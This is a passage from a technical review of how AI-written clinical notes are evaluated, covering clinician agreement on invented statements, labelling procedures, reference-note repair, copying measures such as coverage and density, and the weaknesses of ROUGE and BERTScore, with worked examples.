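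In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the counts needed for a worked example. They had two clinicians label 465 sentences from notes that a language model wrote from ACI-Bench dialogues.

| | Clinician 2: invented | Clinician 2: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1: invented | 24 | 8 |
| Clinician 1: supported | 4 | 429 |

The clinicians agreed on 453 sentences, or 97.4%. A clinician who accepted every sentence without reading it would still have agreed with Clinician 1 on 433 sentences, or 93.1%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is what the clinicians would have reached if each had assigned the same number of each label at random. Clinician 1 marked 6.9% of the sentences as invented and Clinician 2 marked 6.0%, so both would have chosen "invented" for 0.4% of the sentences and "supported" for 87.5%, which gives a p_e of 0.879. Kappa is therefore (0.974 − 0.879) /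 (1 − 0.879), or 0.79.

The same counts show how a summary figure can make performance look better than it is. F1, a common measure, combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of target items that are found. The clinicians' F1 is 0.99 if supported sentences are the target and 0.80 if inventions are. The paper reports both figures, but only the second measures how well the clinicians found errors.

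The two clinicians' labels also give a human benchmark for automatic scorers. If we treat Clinician 1's labels as the truth, Clinician 2 has a detection rate of 75% (24/32) and a false alarm rate of 0.9% (4/433). A scorer with the same rates would be doing as well as a second clinician, and we could not show from one clinician's labels that it was doing better.

Sampling error may partly explain why agreement was so much lower in the Suki audit, since 10 notes contain few inventions. Another likely reason is that the sentences were harder to judge. ACI-Bench's makers had already removed the obvious inventions from the reference notes, leaving the borderline ones, while Bedi and colleagues' clinicians were reading raw machine output. The kappa between those clinicians fell to 0.42 on summaries of hospital stays, where one marked 12 inventions and the other marked 6.

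### Where the disagreement comes from

For *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues hired five general practitioners to evaluate notes for all 57 PriMock57 consultations. For each consultation, every doctor listened to the recording, then corrected five notes and listed their incorrect statements and omissions. The evaluators were not told that four of the notes came from software and one from the consulting doctor. The work took each evaluator about 30 hours.

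They found an average of 3.9 incorrect statements in the software's notes and 1.3 in the doctors' own. The doctors' notes also had an average of 3.9 omissions. Agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. This statistic is related to kappa but can also handle counts and more than two raters, and Krippendorff regards 0.667 as its lowest defensible value. These figures only compare how many errors each doctor counted, so two doctors who each found three errors would agree perfectly even if they had found different ones.

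A senior clinician on the research team then reviewed two of the doctors' notes. The first note contained an ordinary slip, "Wife and children also unwell with vomiting", when the patient had said that one child had vomited. It also described the patient's vomiting as "mainly bilious", a word nobody had used. The senior clinician put this down to habit, since some doctors use "bilious" for any vomit without warning signs. Strictly, the word means the vomit contains bile, which can point to a blocked bowel, so it would fail the rule for narrower terms.

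The senior clinician found nothing wrong in the second note. The statements the evaluators had listed as incorrect were medical conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred. The form had boxes for incorrect statements, omissions and other issues, but none for reasonable inferences, so each evaluator had to decide whether to list them as errors.

The same research group tried to reduce the disagreement by giving evaluators a common list of facts. In the method that Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) describe in *Consultation Checklists*, one expert listens to the recording and writes down everything that came up, relevant or not, with a grade of importance for each item. Other clinicians then check the note against this list instead of the recording. The score has two parts:

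precision = correct items in the note / all items in the note

recall = checklist items present in the note / all checklist items

Three clinicians used the method on 20 real consultations. Alpha was 0.67 for whether each item in the note was correct and 0.74 for whether each checklist item was present. Comparing individual items is a harder test of agreement than comparing totals. When the researchers compared totals, as in the earlier study, alpha was 0.73 for incorrect items and 0.97 for omissions, but the two studies used different consultations and evaluators.

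The checklist for a ten-minute consultation takes about an hour to write and has 56 items on average. It can also be wrong, and then everyone who relies on it will agree on the wrong answer. To measure this, Savkov and colleagues later played the recordings to the evaluators, who changed 3.9% of their verdicts. Most of these changes were from incorrect to correct, because the checklist had caused false alarms by leaving out things the patient did say.

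### A labelling procedure

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who needs labels of their own.

1. Split the note into statements and label each one, keeping the whole sentence in view. Gupta and colleagues labelled sentences, but a sentence such as "Takes lisinopril 20 mg for hypertension" has an acceptable rewording and an invented dose in it, and one label cannot record both. For omissions, the unit is a fact from the dialogue.
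2. Show the clinician the full dialogue and whatever else the software received, such as the patient's age or medication list. Provide the recording if there is one. When the recording and the transcript differ, mark the statement as a transcription error, so that it counts neither for nor against the summarizer.
3. Hide the verdict of any automatic scorer, and do not reveal whether a person or a program wrote the note.
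4. Offer separate labels for a direct statement, a rewording, a clinical inference, a conventional phrase, an invention and a contradiction. For reference notes, add one for examination findings and one for information from the chart. Ask for the passage that supports each accepted statement.
5. Grade the severity of each error against written definitions. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same 171 details without any, kappa was only 0.18. With a written rubric, another pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set.
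6. Have two clinicians label every note independently, or at least a random sample, and calculate kappa separately for inventions and for omissions *before* they discuss their answers.
7. Send the disagreements to a third clinician without saying who chose which label. If an automatic scorer's verdicts are to be part of the comparison, mix them in unmarked. Add some statements on which everyone agreed, since two clinicians can overlook the same error.

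The seventh step addresses the main weakness of the Suki audit. The adjudicator in that audit knew which verdict was the judge's and saw only cases where the clinician and the judge disagreed, so an invention that both had missed could not be counted.

A practice round also helps. Savkov and colleagues had their three evaluators label two practice tasks and settle every disagreement together before starting the real tasks.

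### The reference changes the result

An automatic score that compares a draft with a reference depends heavily on the choice of reference. Moramarco and colleagues tested 18 such metrics with three references for each draft: the consulting doctor's note, the evaluators' own jottings, and the same draft after an evaluator had corrected it. They calculated each metric's correlation with the time evaluators spent on corrections, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, the correlation was 0.33 with the doctor's note as the reference, 0.16 with the jottings and 0.63 with the corrected draft.

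The last figure is high because a corrected draft keeps most of the draft's wording, so the metric only measures how much the evaluator changed. In practice a scorer will have only the doctor's note, and with that as the reference, most of the metrics did worse than counting the draft's sentences, which had a correlation of 0.41. Three did better: Levenshtein distance (0.55), which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other; BERTScore (0.50), which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning; and METEOR, which was only slightly better.

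Some metrics agree better with clinicians' judgements when the reference is more complete. When Savkov and colleagues replaced the doctor's note with a checklist, BERTScore's correlation with those judgements rose from 0.38 to 0.58. The correlation for ROUGE-L, which matches words in the same order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Levenshtein distance, which did best in the earlier study, didn't correlate significantly with the judgements using either reference. It may have done well before because correction time is itself a measure of editing.

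### Repairing a reference note

When an audit finds errors in the reference notes, the bad notes can be discarded or repaired. Adams and colleagues compared these options in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), but they studied hospital discharge summaries rather than dialogues and aimed to train better summarizers. They classed a sentence in a doctor's summary as unsupported if it named a drug, diagnosis or procedure that was absent from the earlier notes, or if its BERTScore against the most similar source sentences was below 0.75. By this rule, 59% of about a million sentences were unsupported. Of those, 15% contained no unsupported medical term and failed on similarity alone, so the 59% figure reflects differences in wording as well as content.

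They then trained a model to rewrite the unsupported sentences. In one example, the model removes two cough medicines that the source does not mention, keeps the cough, and adds a breathing device that it does mention. When a summarization model was trained on the original references, 36.8% of the medical terms in its summaries had no support in the source. Discarding poorly supported references reduced this to 18.4%, and revising them reduced it to between 3.8% and 5.6%, depending on how the researchers chose among candidate rewrites. A clinician who rated ten cases found the summaries more consistent with the source after revision (3.5 out of 5, up from 1.5) but less coherent (2.7, down from 3.5).

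This success does not transfer directly to scoring. One of the selection rules picked the rewrite with the highest BERTScore against the source, which favours rewrites that stay close to the source's words. For a clinic note, this rule could select a rewrite that changes "dyspnea" back to "short of breath", and the reference would then contain the copying that a good score should not reward. The researchers saw a similar problem and tested a second rule that penalised copying.

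The safer way to repair a reference note is to correct the content and leave the wording alone. Fox and colleagues instructed their model to do this, with minimal edits in the original clinician's style. It still made 19 edits per PriMock57 note and 16 per ACI-Bench note, and 17 of the 98 repaired notes failed the final check. Gupta and colleagues chose not to repair their notes automatically, because the system under test would then have partly written the standard used to score it. They released corrected labels instead. Labels are enough for most purposes, because a scorer can use them to drop unsupported statements from the reference. A clinician can approve any repair that is still necessary.

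### Scoring the reference note as a control

An audited reference note can also be used to test the faithfulness score itself. The audit yields a set of statements that a clinician wrote in clinical language and that other clinicians have traced to the dialogue. A good faithfulness score should be high for these statements. If it is low for many of them, it must be measuring wording, because the dialogue supports their content.

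This control removes every statement in the reference note that the audit labelled as an invention, a contradiction, an unspoken examination finding or a detail from the chart, and sets the clinical inferences aside as a separate group. The score then compares the remaining statements with the dialogue, because comparing them with the reference note would only match the text with itself. The share of these statements that the score rejects is its false alarm rate on faithful text. Scoring a version of the note in the patient's own words also helps. Notes A and B in the earlier example contain the same facts, so any difference between their scores is a penalty for rewording.

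The audit has to come first, because a perfect faithfulness metric should reject about half the claims in the therapists' notes. Without clinicians' labels, nobody could tell whether those rejections were correct or the metric had failed to recognise synonyms.

In the labels from Gupta and colleagues, 102 of the 1,878 sentences contain a confirmed invention and 1,776 do not. If a score flags 30% of all the sentences, or 563, then even if it catches all 102 inventions, the other 461 flags are false alarms, which is 26% of the 1,776 sentences with no confirmed invention. Such a score would be useless for comparing two scribes, because the one that copied more would look more faithful.

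A score that accepts everything would also pass this control, so the scorer must test it on notes with planted errors too. A false alarm rate that sounds low may still be too high, because inventions are rare. At 5%, the score would wrongly flag 89 of the 1,776 sentences, nearly as many as the 102 it should find.

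## Measuring how much a note copies from the dialogue

To find out whether a faithfulness score merely rewards copying, evaluators have to measure copying separately. The usual measures come from *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which compared the styles of news summaries from 38 publishers.

Their program starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest run of words from that point that also appears in the source. It marks the run as a copied fragment, which can be a single word, and continues from the next word. A word that appears nowhere in the source counts as new. The fragments give two figures:

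coverage = total length of the copied fragments / words in the summary

density = sum of the squared lengths of the copied fragments / words in the summary

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source. Density is an average over all the summary's words, where each copied word counts as the length of its fragment and each new word counts as zero, so it rises when words are copied in long runs. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words. Its coverage is 7/10, or 0.7, and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. Some later papers describe density as the average length of the copied fragments, but that average is 3.5 in this example.

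Many researchers also report the share of new word sequences, usually pairs or triples of adjacent words that never occur together in the source. All these measures are still in use, for example in *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), which describes a method for generating biomedical abstracts.

"Coverage" has other meanings in this literature. *SAUCE* (2026), a method for scoring conversation summaries, lowers coverage when the summary omits details, so a high value in SAUCE indicates completeness rather than copying.

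### Scoring the five example notes

In the earlier example, the patient says, "I get short of breath when I climb the stairs. I take Zestril for my blood pressure. No vomiting." If the program ignores case and punctuation, Note A has three copied fragments: "short of breath when I climb the stairs" (eight words), "take Zestril for" (three) and "blood pressure no vomiting" (four). Its density is (64 + 9 + 16)/15, or 5.9. The last fragment crosses a full stop. If fragments had to end at full stops, the density would be 5.4. A scorer should state such choices because they change the result.

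| Note | Coverage | Density | New word pairs | Would a clinician accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied | 15/15 (100%) | 5.9 | 2/14 (14%) | Yes |
| B: reworded | 2/9 (22%) | 0.2 | 8/8 (100%) | Yes |
| C: Note A with an invented dose | 15/17 (88%) | 5.0 | 5/16 (31%) | No |
| D: Note A without "No" | 14/14 (100%) | 5.6 | 3/13 (23%) | No |
| E: Note B without "No" | 1/8 (13%) | 0.1 | 7/7 (100%) | No |

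Note D has the same perfect coverage as Note A, and Note B's coverage is almost as low as Note E's. No cut-off can fix this, because any minimum low enough to accept Note B also accepts Notes C and D.

Word order is another weakness. Grusky and colleagues warn that a summary can rearrange the source's words to express ideas the source does not contain. For example, everything in the note "No Zestril. Vomiting when I climb the stairs" is false, but the note has a coverage of 100% and a density of 3.5.

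Real clinical notes have much higher coverage than Note B, averaging about 76% in the corpus of Krishna and colleagues. This is partly because a long conversation contains most of the common words used in any note. Even in the short example, the only words Note B shares with the dialogue are the common words "for" and "no". Coverage is therefore comparable only between notes written from the same dialogues. Notes also vary widely in how much they condense the dialogue. Hossain and colleagues report about 2.5 words of dialogue for each word of the note in ACI-Bench, but 13 in their rehabilitation sessions.

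A note sentence can be supported by the dialogue without resembling it. *ACI-BENCH* reports that annotators linked 95% of the sentences in the validation set's reference notes to passages in the transcript, yet the average text similarity between the linked passages was only 0.12. Doctors also want some sentences copied, and the annotators had a separate label for those the doctor dictated word for word, which a note would normally keep unchanged.

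### Why early systems encouraged copying

Before large language models, neural summarizers made errors that copying could prevent. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes a news summarizer that could write only the 50,000 words in its fixed vocabulary. It replaced names outside the vocabulary with a placeholder and often swapped rare words for common ones. When an article reported that Nigeria's new president was confident his administration could "thwart criminals", the summarizer changed "thwart" to "destabilize" and then wrote that he could "destabilize nigeria's economy". In a clinical note, the same weakness could remove a drug's name or replace it with a more common one.

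Their solution, the pointer-generator network, can either generate a word from the vocabulary or copy one from the source. For each word of the summary, it calculates three things:

- a probability for every word in the vocabulary, P_vocab;
- an attention weight a_i for each position i in the source, with the weights adding up to 1;
- a switch between 0 and 1, p_gen, which sets how much the network relies on generating.

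The probability that the next word is w combines them:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (sum of a_i over the positions where w occurs)

Suppose the network has written "Takes" and the next word should be the name of the patient's drug. "Zestril" is outside the vocabulary but has 0.9 of the attention, while "lisinopril" has a vocabulary probability of 0.6 but never occurs in the dialogue. With p_gen at 0.2, "Zestril" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and "lisinopril" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the network copies. With p_gen at 0.8, "Zestril" gets 0.18 and "lisinopril" 0.48, so it rewords. Both names are faithful here, but the higher p_gen can also let the network name a drug the patient has never taken.

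The trained network copied far more than human writers do. Its average p_gen, the probability of generating a word rather than copying one, rose to about 0.53 during training, when it was given the preceding words of the human summary, but was only 0.17 when it wrote without them. See and colleagues found that it copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries. The older summarizer had produced more new word sequences, but many of them were errors, so a high share of new wording is no better a sign of quality than a high share of copying.

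*FEQA* (2020), a later study of faithfulness in news summaries, supported the case for copying. It found that factual errors became more frequent as models' wording moved further from the source's. Michalopoulos and colleagues used the copying mechanism for clinical notes. They built it into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and gave the model a list of the medical terms in the conversation to guide it.

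### A penalty for generating words

Joshi, Katariya and colleagues (2020), in *Dr. Summarize*, tested whether doctors would prefer notes from a model that copied more. They cut text chats from a telemedicine service into snippets, each running from one doctor's question to the next. Doctors from the service summarized the snippets as they would for a clinical note, producing 1,690 labelled examples: 1,365 for training, 158 for validation and 167 for testing.

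The researchers started with a pointer-generator network trained on news. On the medical chats its average p_gen was 0.2, but after further training on the doctors' summaries it was 0.4. They worried that a model that generated so much would invent medical facts, so they trained another version with a penalty. Training adjusts a network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and they added this term to it:

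δ × p_gen

The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty, and they used 1.0. The rest of the loss falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the word the doctor wrote, so the penalty discourages generation without forbidding it. If the doctor wrote "lisinopril" in the made-up case above, raising p_gen from 0.2 to 0.8 would add 0.6 to the penalty but cut the rest of the loss by 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 0.48/0.12), so the total loss would still fall.

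Two doctors compared the summaries without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the penalised model on 37.1% of the snippets and the original on 18.5%. They judged both good on 38.9% and neither on 5.3%. If they compared all 167 test snippets, they preferred the penalised model on about 62 and the original on about 31, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When they rated each model separately, the penalised model captured all or most of the relevant facts in 80% of the snippets, compared with 60% for the original.

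This is good evidence that copying helped a small model with little training data, but weak evidence that doctors prefer copying to competent rewording, because the original model often wrote nonsense. For example, when a patient described the phlegm as dark green, the model wrote "the color is the phlegm". Nobody compared the penalised model with anything like Note B.

The penalty also had no consistent effect on negation. The F1 score for correctly negated terms fell from 70.1 to 67.3 on the test set but rose from 71.2 to 76.9 on the validation set. A more elaborate model, with a switch for negation and extra attention to medical terms, reached 78.0 on the test set. The doctors only slightly preferred it to the original, by 26.9% to 25.7%, apparently because the more elaborate model's sentences were less coherent.

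### How copied words mislead

The examples in *Dr. Summarize* show that a summary can use the right words and still be wrong. In conversation, a symptom or treatment is often named in one turn and denied in another. One doctor asked whether the patient had taken any medication, and the patient answered "no". The original model wrote "took medication for it", which repeats the question's wording but loses the answer. It made the opposite mistake with a patient who did have chest pain when coughing, writing "no chest pain while coughing".

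A summarizer can also mistake the doctor's question for the patient's answer. When a doctor asked for a pain score from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst, the patient replied "4-5". The original model wrote "pain is severe pain is 10 on a scale of 1-10". Every word of that summary occurs in the snippet, so its coverage is 100%. The penalised model gave the correct score. The researchers had removed the labels "Doctor" and "Patient" before training, which probably contributed to the error because the model had to infer who was speaking.

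Better models have not eliminated this kind of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the clinician had given advice about those risks. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, has one category that includes questions rewritten as statements and another for swapped speakers.

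Details can be correct one at a time but wrong in combination. A patient in the telemedicine data had taken isotretinoin, an acne drug, but had stopped five months earlier, and was taking nothing for bradycardia (a slow heartbeat). The two models summarized this very differently:

| | Original model | Penalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "not on isotretenoin for acne but off of bradycardia for last 5 months" | Had been on isotretinoin for acne but off it for the last five months |
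| Medical terms from the snippet | Acne, bradycardia, isotretinoin | Acne, isotretinoin |
| Coverage | 12/13 (92%) | 15/15 (100%) |
| Density | 2.8 | 15 |

The second summary is paraphrased here, but its scores are for the model's own words. The original model attached the five months to the wrong thing, as if bradycardia were a drug that the patient had stopped taking. Yet its summary has more of the right medical terms, so it would score higher on a count of matching terms. The penalised model left out the untreated bradycardia, but what it did write is correct.

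Density distinguishes these two summaries because the better one is a single unbroken quotation, while the worse one joins five fragments. Density still isn't a test of faithfulness, since Note D has a density of 5.6 and Note B has 0.2. At most, high coverage with low density is a reason to check how a summary's fragments fit together.

A missing detail can be as harmful as a wrong connection. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues checked, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note had "500mg up to four times daily", half the prescribed maximum.

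Statements can also go out of date during a visit. A clinician in the same study proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the scribes recorded the spica as applied. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published classifications, because the clinician had mentioned the device and the scribes had not just dropped a "not". All their examples came from this one consultation, so they don't establish how often the error occurs. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which presents a form for rating summaries of clinical notes, also counts a statement as an error if it was once correct but is out of date when the summary is written.

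Fox and colleagues did not measure copying, so their study cannot show how many scribe errors copying causes. The best figures on copied text come from news. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries made only of sentences or clauses taken from the article. Of these, 30.3% had at least one of five types of problem. One summary joined a clause about the deaths of more than 200 climbers on Everest to a clause about cleaning up the mountain's trash, so it read as if the climbers had died while cleaning. Most of the problems were less serious, such as a "he" or "that's why" with nothing to refer to. The two types that made a summary false affected 3.9% and 1.1% of the summaries. Copying clearly prevents many errors, but not all of them. The risk of error may be higher in conversations, where an answer often makes no sense without its question.

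### When better faithfulness is only more copying

If copying usually makes a summary more faithful, a developer can raise a faithfulness score without making the model better at rewording. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) developed a control for this. They divided a collection of news sentences and their headlines into quarters by the coverage of the headlines. They then trained a separate copy of BART on each quarter, so the copies differed in how much they had learned to reuse the source's words. Three crowd workers judged each model's output for 200 articles.

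The four models form a curve that shows how much copying alone can increase faithfulness. A new method is a real improvement only if it is above the curve, meaning it is more faithful than a plain model with the same coverage. The last column below gives the curve's value, estimated by linear interpolation between the two nearest models.

| Model | Coverage | Judged faithful | Expected from copying alone |
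|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | On the curve |
| Trained on the next quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | On the curve |
| Trained on the next quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | On the curve |
| Trained on the quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | On the curve |
| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
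| Dependency arc entailment | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, and dependency arc entailment trains only on words that an automatic checker accepts. Both methods produce summaries that are three to four points more faithful than those of the model trained on all the data, but they also copy more, and neither reaches the curve.

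Ladhak and colleagues' own selector does better, at about 2.5 points above the curve, and it copies less than the model trained on all the data. It takes one headline from each of the four models, uses a trained classifier to discard those that look unfaithful, and keeps the one that copies least. When the researchers used human judgements to choose among the same four headlines, 98% of the chosen ones were faithful, with a coverage of 63.6%. The four therefore usually included a faithful headline with much new wording.

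The effect may differ in size for clinical notes, where rewording often means replacing a lay term with a standard medical one, but the method would still work. A buyer comparing scribes could have one language model write notes from the same dialogues under several prompts, from "keep the patient's words" to "use clinical terminology", and ask clinicians to label the errors. Plotting faithfulness against coverage would show whether a scribe is more faithful than its amount of copying predicts.

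Developers still accept less new wording to make summaries more faithful. *BLooP* (2026) steers a language model towards word pairs that occur in the source. In a test on news articles, a Llama model used 4.0% of the new words in the human summaries without this steering and 2.0% with it. That loss may be worthwhile in a news summary, but in a clinical note the lost words could include medical terms such as "dyspnea" and "lisinopril".

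### How much current models copy

Current language models build words from smaller pieces, so they can write an unfamiliar drug name without a special copying mechanism. It is uncertain how much they still copy when writing notes from dialogue, because recent studies have mostly measured copying in other kinds of text. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared human-written and model-written versions of very short summaries of scientific papers, and found that people used more new word sequences than any of the models. Among the models, Llama 4 and gpt-oss copied the least, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept more of the source's wording.

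*SAUCE* is closer to clinical use because it studies conversations. It describes the summaries by Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 as similar to extracts because they tended to keep specific wording. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 added fewer outside details and scored higher for faithfulness. The paper suggests that small models may quote more because they are less able to interpret. If so, this is another case where a higher score doesn't reflect better understanding.

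The drafts that Cho and colleagues studied contain many clinical terms, which is only weak evidence that commercial scribes reword a good deal. Clinicians also use such terms aloud, and nobody can calculate the drafts' coverage without the dialogues.

One of the original reasons for copying was to keep the note close to its evidence, and software can now do this by attaching quotations to the note's claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how often models support their clinical claims with exact quotations. Under the strictest rule for matching quotations to claims, Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 97.9% of its claims, GPT-5.4 for 98.3%, and the older GPT-4.1 mini for 34.4%. A scribe could therefore write "dyspnea on exertion" and attach the patient's sentence about the stairs. But an exact quotation doesn't prove the claim, since a quotation containing the "10" from the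 doctor's question about pain would also pass.

Copying is best reported beside faithfulness, as a description of style. Grusky and colleagues plotted each publisher's coverage and density to show how its summaries were written, not whether they were true. For clinical notes, it is useful to compare coverage with that of the reference notes for the same dialogues. A scribe with far higher coverage probably writes notes that read like transcripts, and clinicians may have to translate them into medical terms. Far lower coverage could mean heavy use of medical terms or a lot of invented content, and distinguishing the two requires checking the statements. In the example, the entry for Note B would be "coverage 22%, no invented statements", and the entry for Note D would be "coverage 100%, one contradiction".

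## Scoring by word overlap and text similarity

Coverage describes how a note is written, but researchers also use word overlap and text similarity to score its quality. The best-known of these scores are ROUGE and BERTScore. Both compare a generated note with another text, and the meaning of the result depends on which text is used.

Comparing a draft with the reference note measures how closely it resembles what a clinician wrote, while comparing it with the source dialogue measures how closely it follows what people said. A results table may report both under the same name, so a reader who finds "BERTScore" in a table should first check what the notes were compared with. Kalavantavanich and colleagues keep the two comparisons separate, using ROUGE-L and BLEURT (a similarity score that a neural network learns from examples) to compare drafts with physicians' notes, and an LLM judge to check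 them against the transcript.

### How the scores work

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced a package of scores to replace human judges, who would have needed over 3,000 hours for one large evaluation of news summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share. Lin defined it as recall, but many later papers report F1, which also takes precision into account:

precision = shared words / words in the draft

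recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the draft + words in the reference)

ROUGE-L counts only the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three of its four words with the reference, so ROUGE-1 gives both 0.75. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the first and 0.5 to the second. This penalises the changed order, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

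Neither version gives any credit for synonyms. Lin checked the scores against judges' estimates of how much of a human summary's content each machine summary contained. This tested the summaries for completeness but not for invented content.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity, so "vomiting" can get partial credit for "emesis". A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the words around it. BERTScore compares every token in the draft with every token in the reference and keeps each token's highest similarity score. The average of these scores over the draft's tokens is the precision, and the average over the reference's tokens is the recall.

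Words with similar numbers can still differ in meaning, however. Two blood pressure drugs appear in similar sentences, so their names can match well even though swapping them would be a serious error. Averaging also reduces the effect of a one-word mistake on the score.

### The five notes, scored twice

The table gives the ROUGE-1 F1 of each note in the earlier example, first with Note B as the reference and then with the 19-word dialogue.

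| Note | Would a clinician accept it? | Compared with Note B | Compared with the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied | Yes | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| B: reworded | Yes | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| C: Note A with an invented dose | No | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| D: Note A without "No" | No | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| E: Note B without "No" | No | 0.94 | 0.07 |

Note A has 15 words and Note B has nine, but they share only "for" and "no", so Note A's F1 is 2 × 2 / (15 + 9), or 0.17. All eight words of Note E occur in Note B, so its F1 is 2 × 8 / (8 + 9), or 0.94. Note E, which falsely reports vomiting, therefore scores more than five times as high as Note A, which is true. ROUGE-L gives the same results throughout the table because the shared words always appear in the same order. Stemming, an option that treats "take" and "takes" as one word, raises Note A's score only to 0.25.

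Comparing the notes with the dialogue reverses the bias. The copied notes score well, including the two false ones, while the clinician's own note scores 0.14. ROUGE-1 precision against the dialogue is almost the same as coverage, so it has all the same faults.

Averaging the two columns can still rank a faithful note below false ones. The average happens to put both faithful notes on top here, though Note A leads Note E by less than 0.02. But suppose another clinician writes a faithful note that reads "SOB on exertion. ACE inhibitor for high BP. Denies vomiting." ("SOB" means "short of breath", and lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor.) This note scores 0.32 against Note B and 0.14 against the dialogue, so its average of 0.23 is far below that of every false note in the table.

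A missing "no" also lowers the score less as notes get longer. The drop is 0.06 in the nine-word Note B, but would be less than 0.002 in a note of 320 words, the average length in the corpus of Krishna and colleagues. This is why planted errors of this kind barely change the score.

BERTScore should penalize Note A less, but it would probably still score Note E higher. Suppose every word of Note E finds a perfect match in Note B, and the best match for the missing "no" scores only 0.3. Precision is then 1, recall is (8 + 0.3)/9, or 0.92, and F1 is 0.96. Note A could beat that only if the words of "short of breath when I climb the stairs" matched "dyspnea on exertion" almost perfectly.

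Real notes have the same problem. *An Empirical Study of Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Encounters* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) includes a reference note for a patient who "has had some suicidal thoughts, but no plans". In the generated version, she denies any history of suicidal ideation. The reference contains 17 of the 20 words in the generated version, which therefore has a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.85.

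Their dataset, MTS-Dialog, also shows the opposite bias. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote its dialogues from existing notes and were allowed to put technical terms into plain speech. "Open reduction internal fixation" could become "We will have to do surgery on it", which shares no words with the original term.

### Which scores follow omissions, and which follow inventions

The fullest comparison of these scores on clinical notes predates the language models now used to write such notes. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, tested 21 scores on seven datasets, including one of radiology reports. BART and a pointer-generator model produced the notes written from dialogue. Annotators with a medical background, rather than practising clinicians, counted the invented and omitted facts in each text.

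The table gives correlations for two of the datasets: 400 short note sections from MTS-Dialog and 54 whole notes from a private collection. All the scores except BARTScore use the reference note in the ways described above. BARTScore uses the BART model to measure how probable one text is, given another. A useful score falls as errors increase, so its correlation should be close to −1.

| Score | Inventions, MTS-Dialog | Omissions, MTS-Dialog | Inventions, whole notes | Omissions, whole notes |
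|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.02 | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | −0.16 | 0.06 | −0.73 | −0.46 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | −0.08 | −0.44 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.02 | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| BERTScore F1 | −0.08 | −0.56 | −0.49 | −0.79 |
| BARTScore | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.66 | −0.41 |

Recall is good at detecting omissions but bad at detecting inventions, because added text can never lower it. If Note A is the reference and Note C is the draft, all 15 words of the reference are still in the draft, so ROUGE-1 recall is 1.0. The invented "20 mg" lowers only precision, to 15/17, so a developer who reports recall alone will miss it.

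Precision does better on inventions in the whole notes, with a correlation of −0.73, but that figure probably overstates how well it works. The reference notes in this collection began as drafts from summarization models, and Ben Abacha and colleagues warn that this makes word overlap more likely. Moramarco and colleagues found a similar effect when they used a corrected draft as the reference. On MTS-Dialog, where the references were written independently of any model, the correlation was only −0.16.

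The low figures for MTS-Dialog also call for some caution. The four models that wrote those sections invented only 1% to 4% of their facts, so most sections had no inventions and any correlation would be hard to detect. But real scribes also rarely invent facts, so a score that works only when inventions are common isn't very useful.

Across all seven datasets, ROUGE-1 recall has a published average correlation of −0.20 with inventions and −0.46 with omissions, although the paper's separate results for omissions average −0.42. Most of the difference between inventions and omissions comes from the three datasets in which annotators counted facts. In the other four, which have 540 to 3,397 note sections each, annotators counted wrong or missing phrases. The correlations there were weak, ranging from −0.09 to −0.33 for inventions and from −0.15 to −0.21 for omissions.

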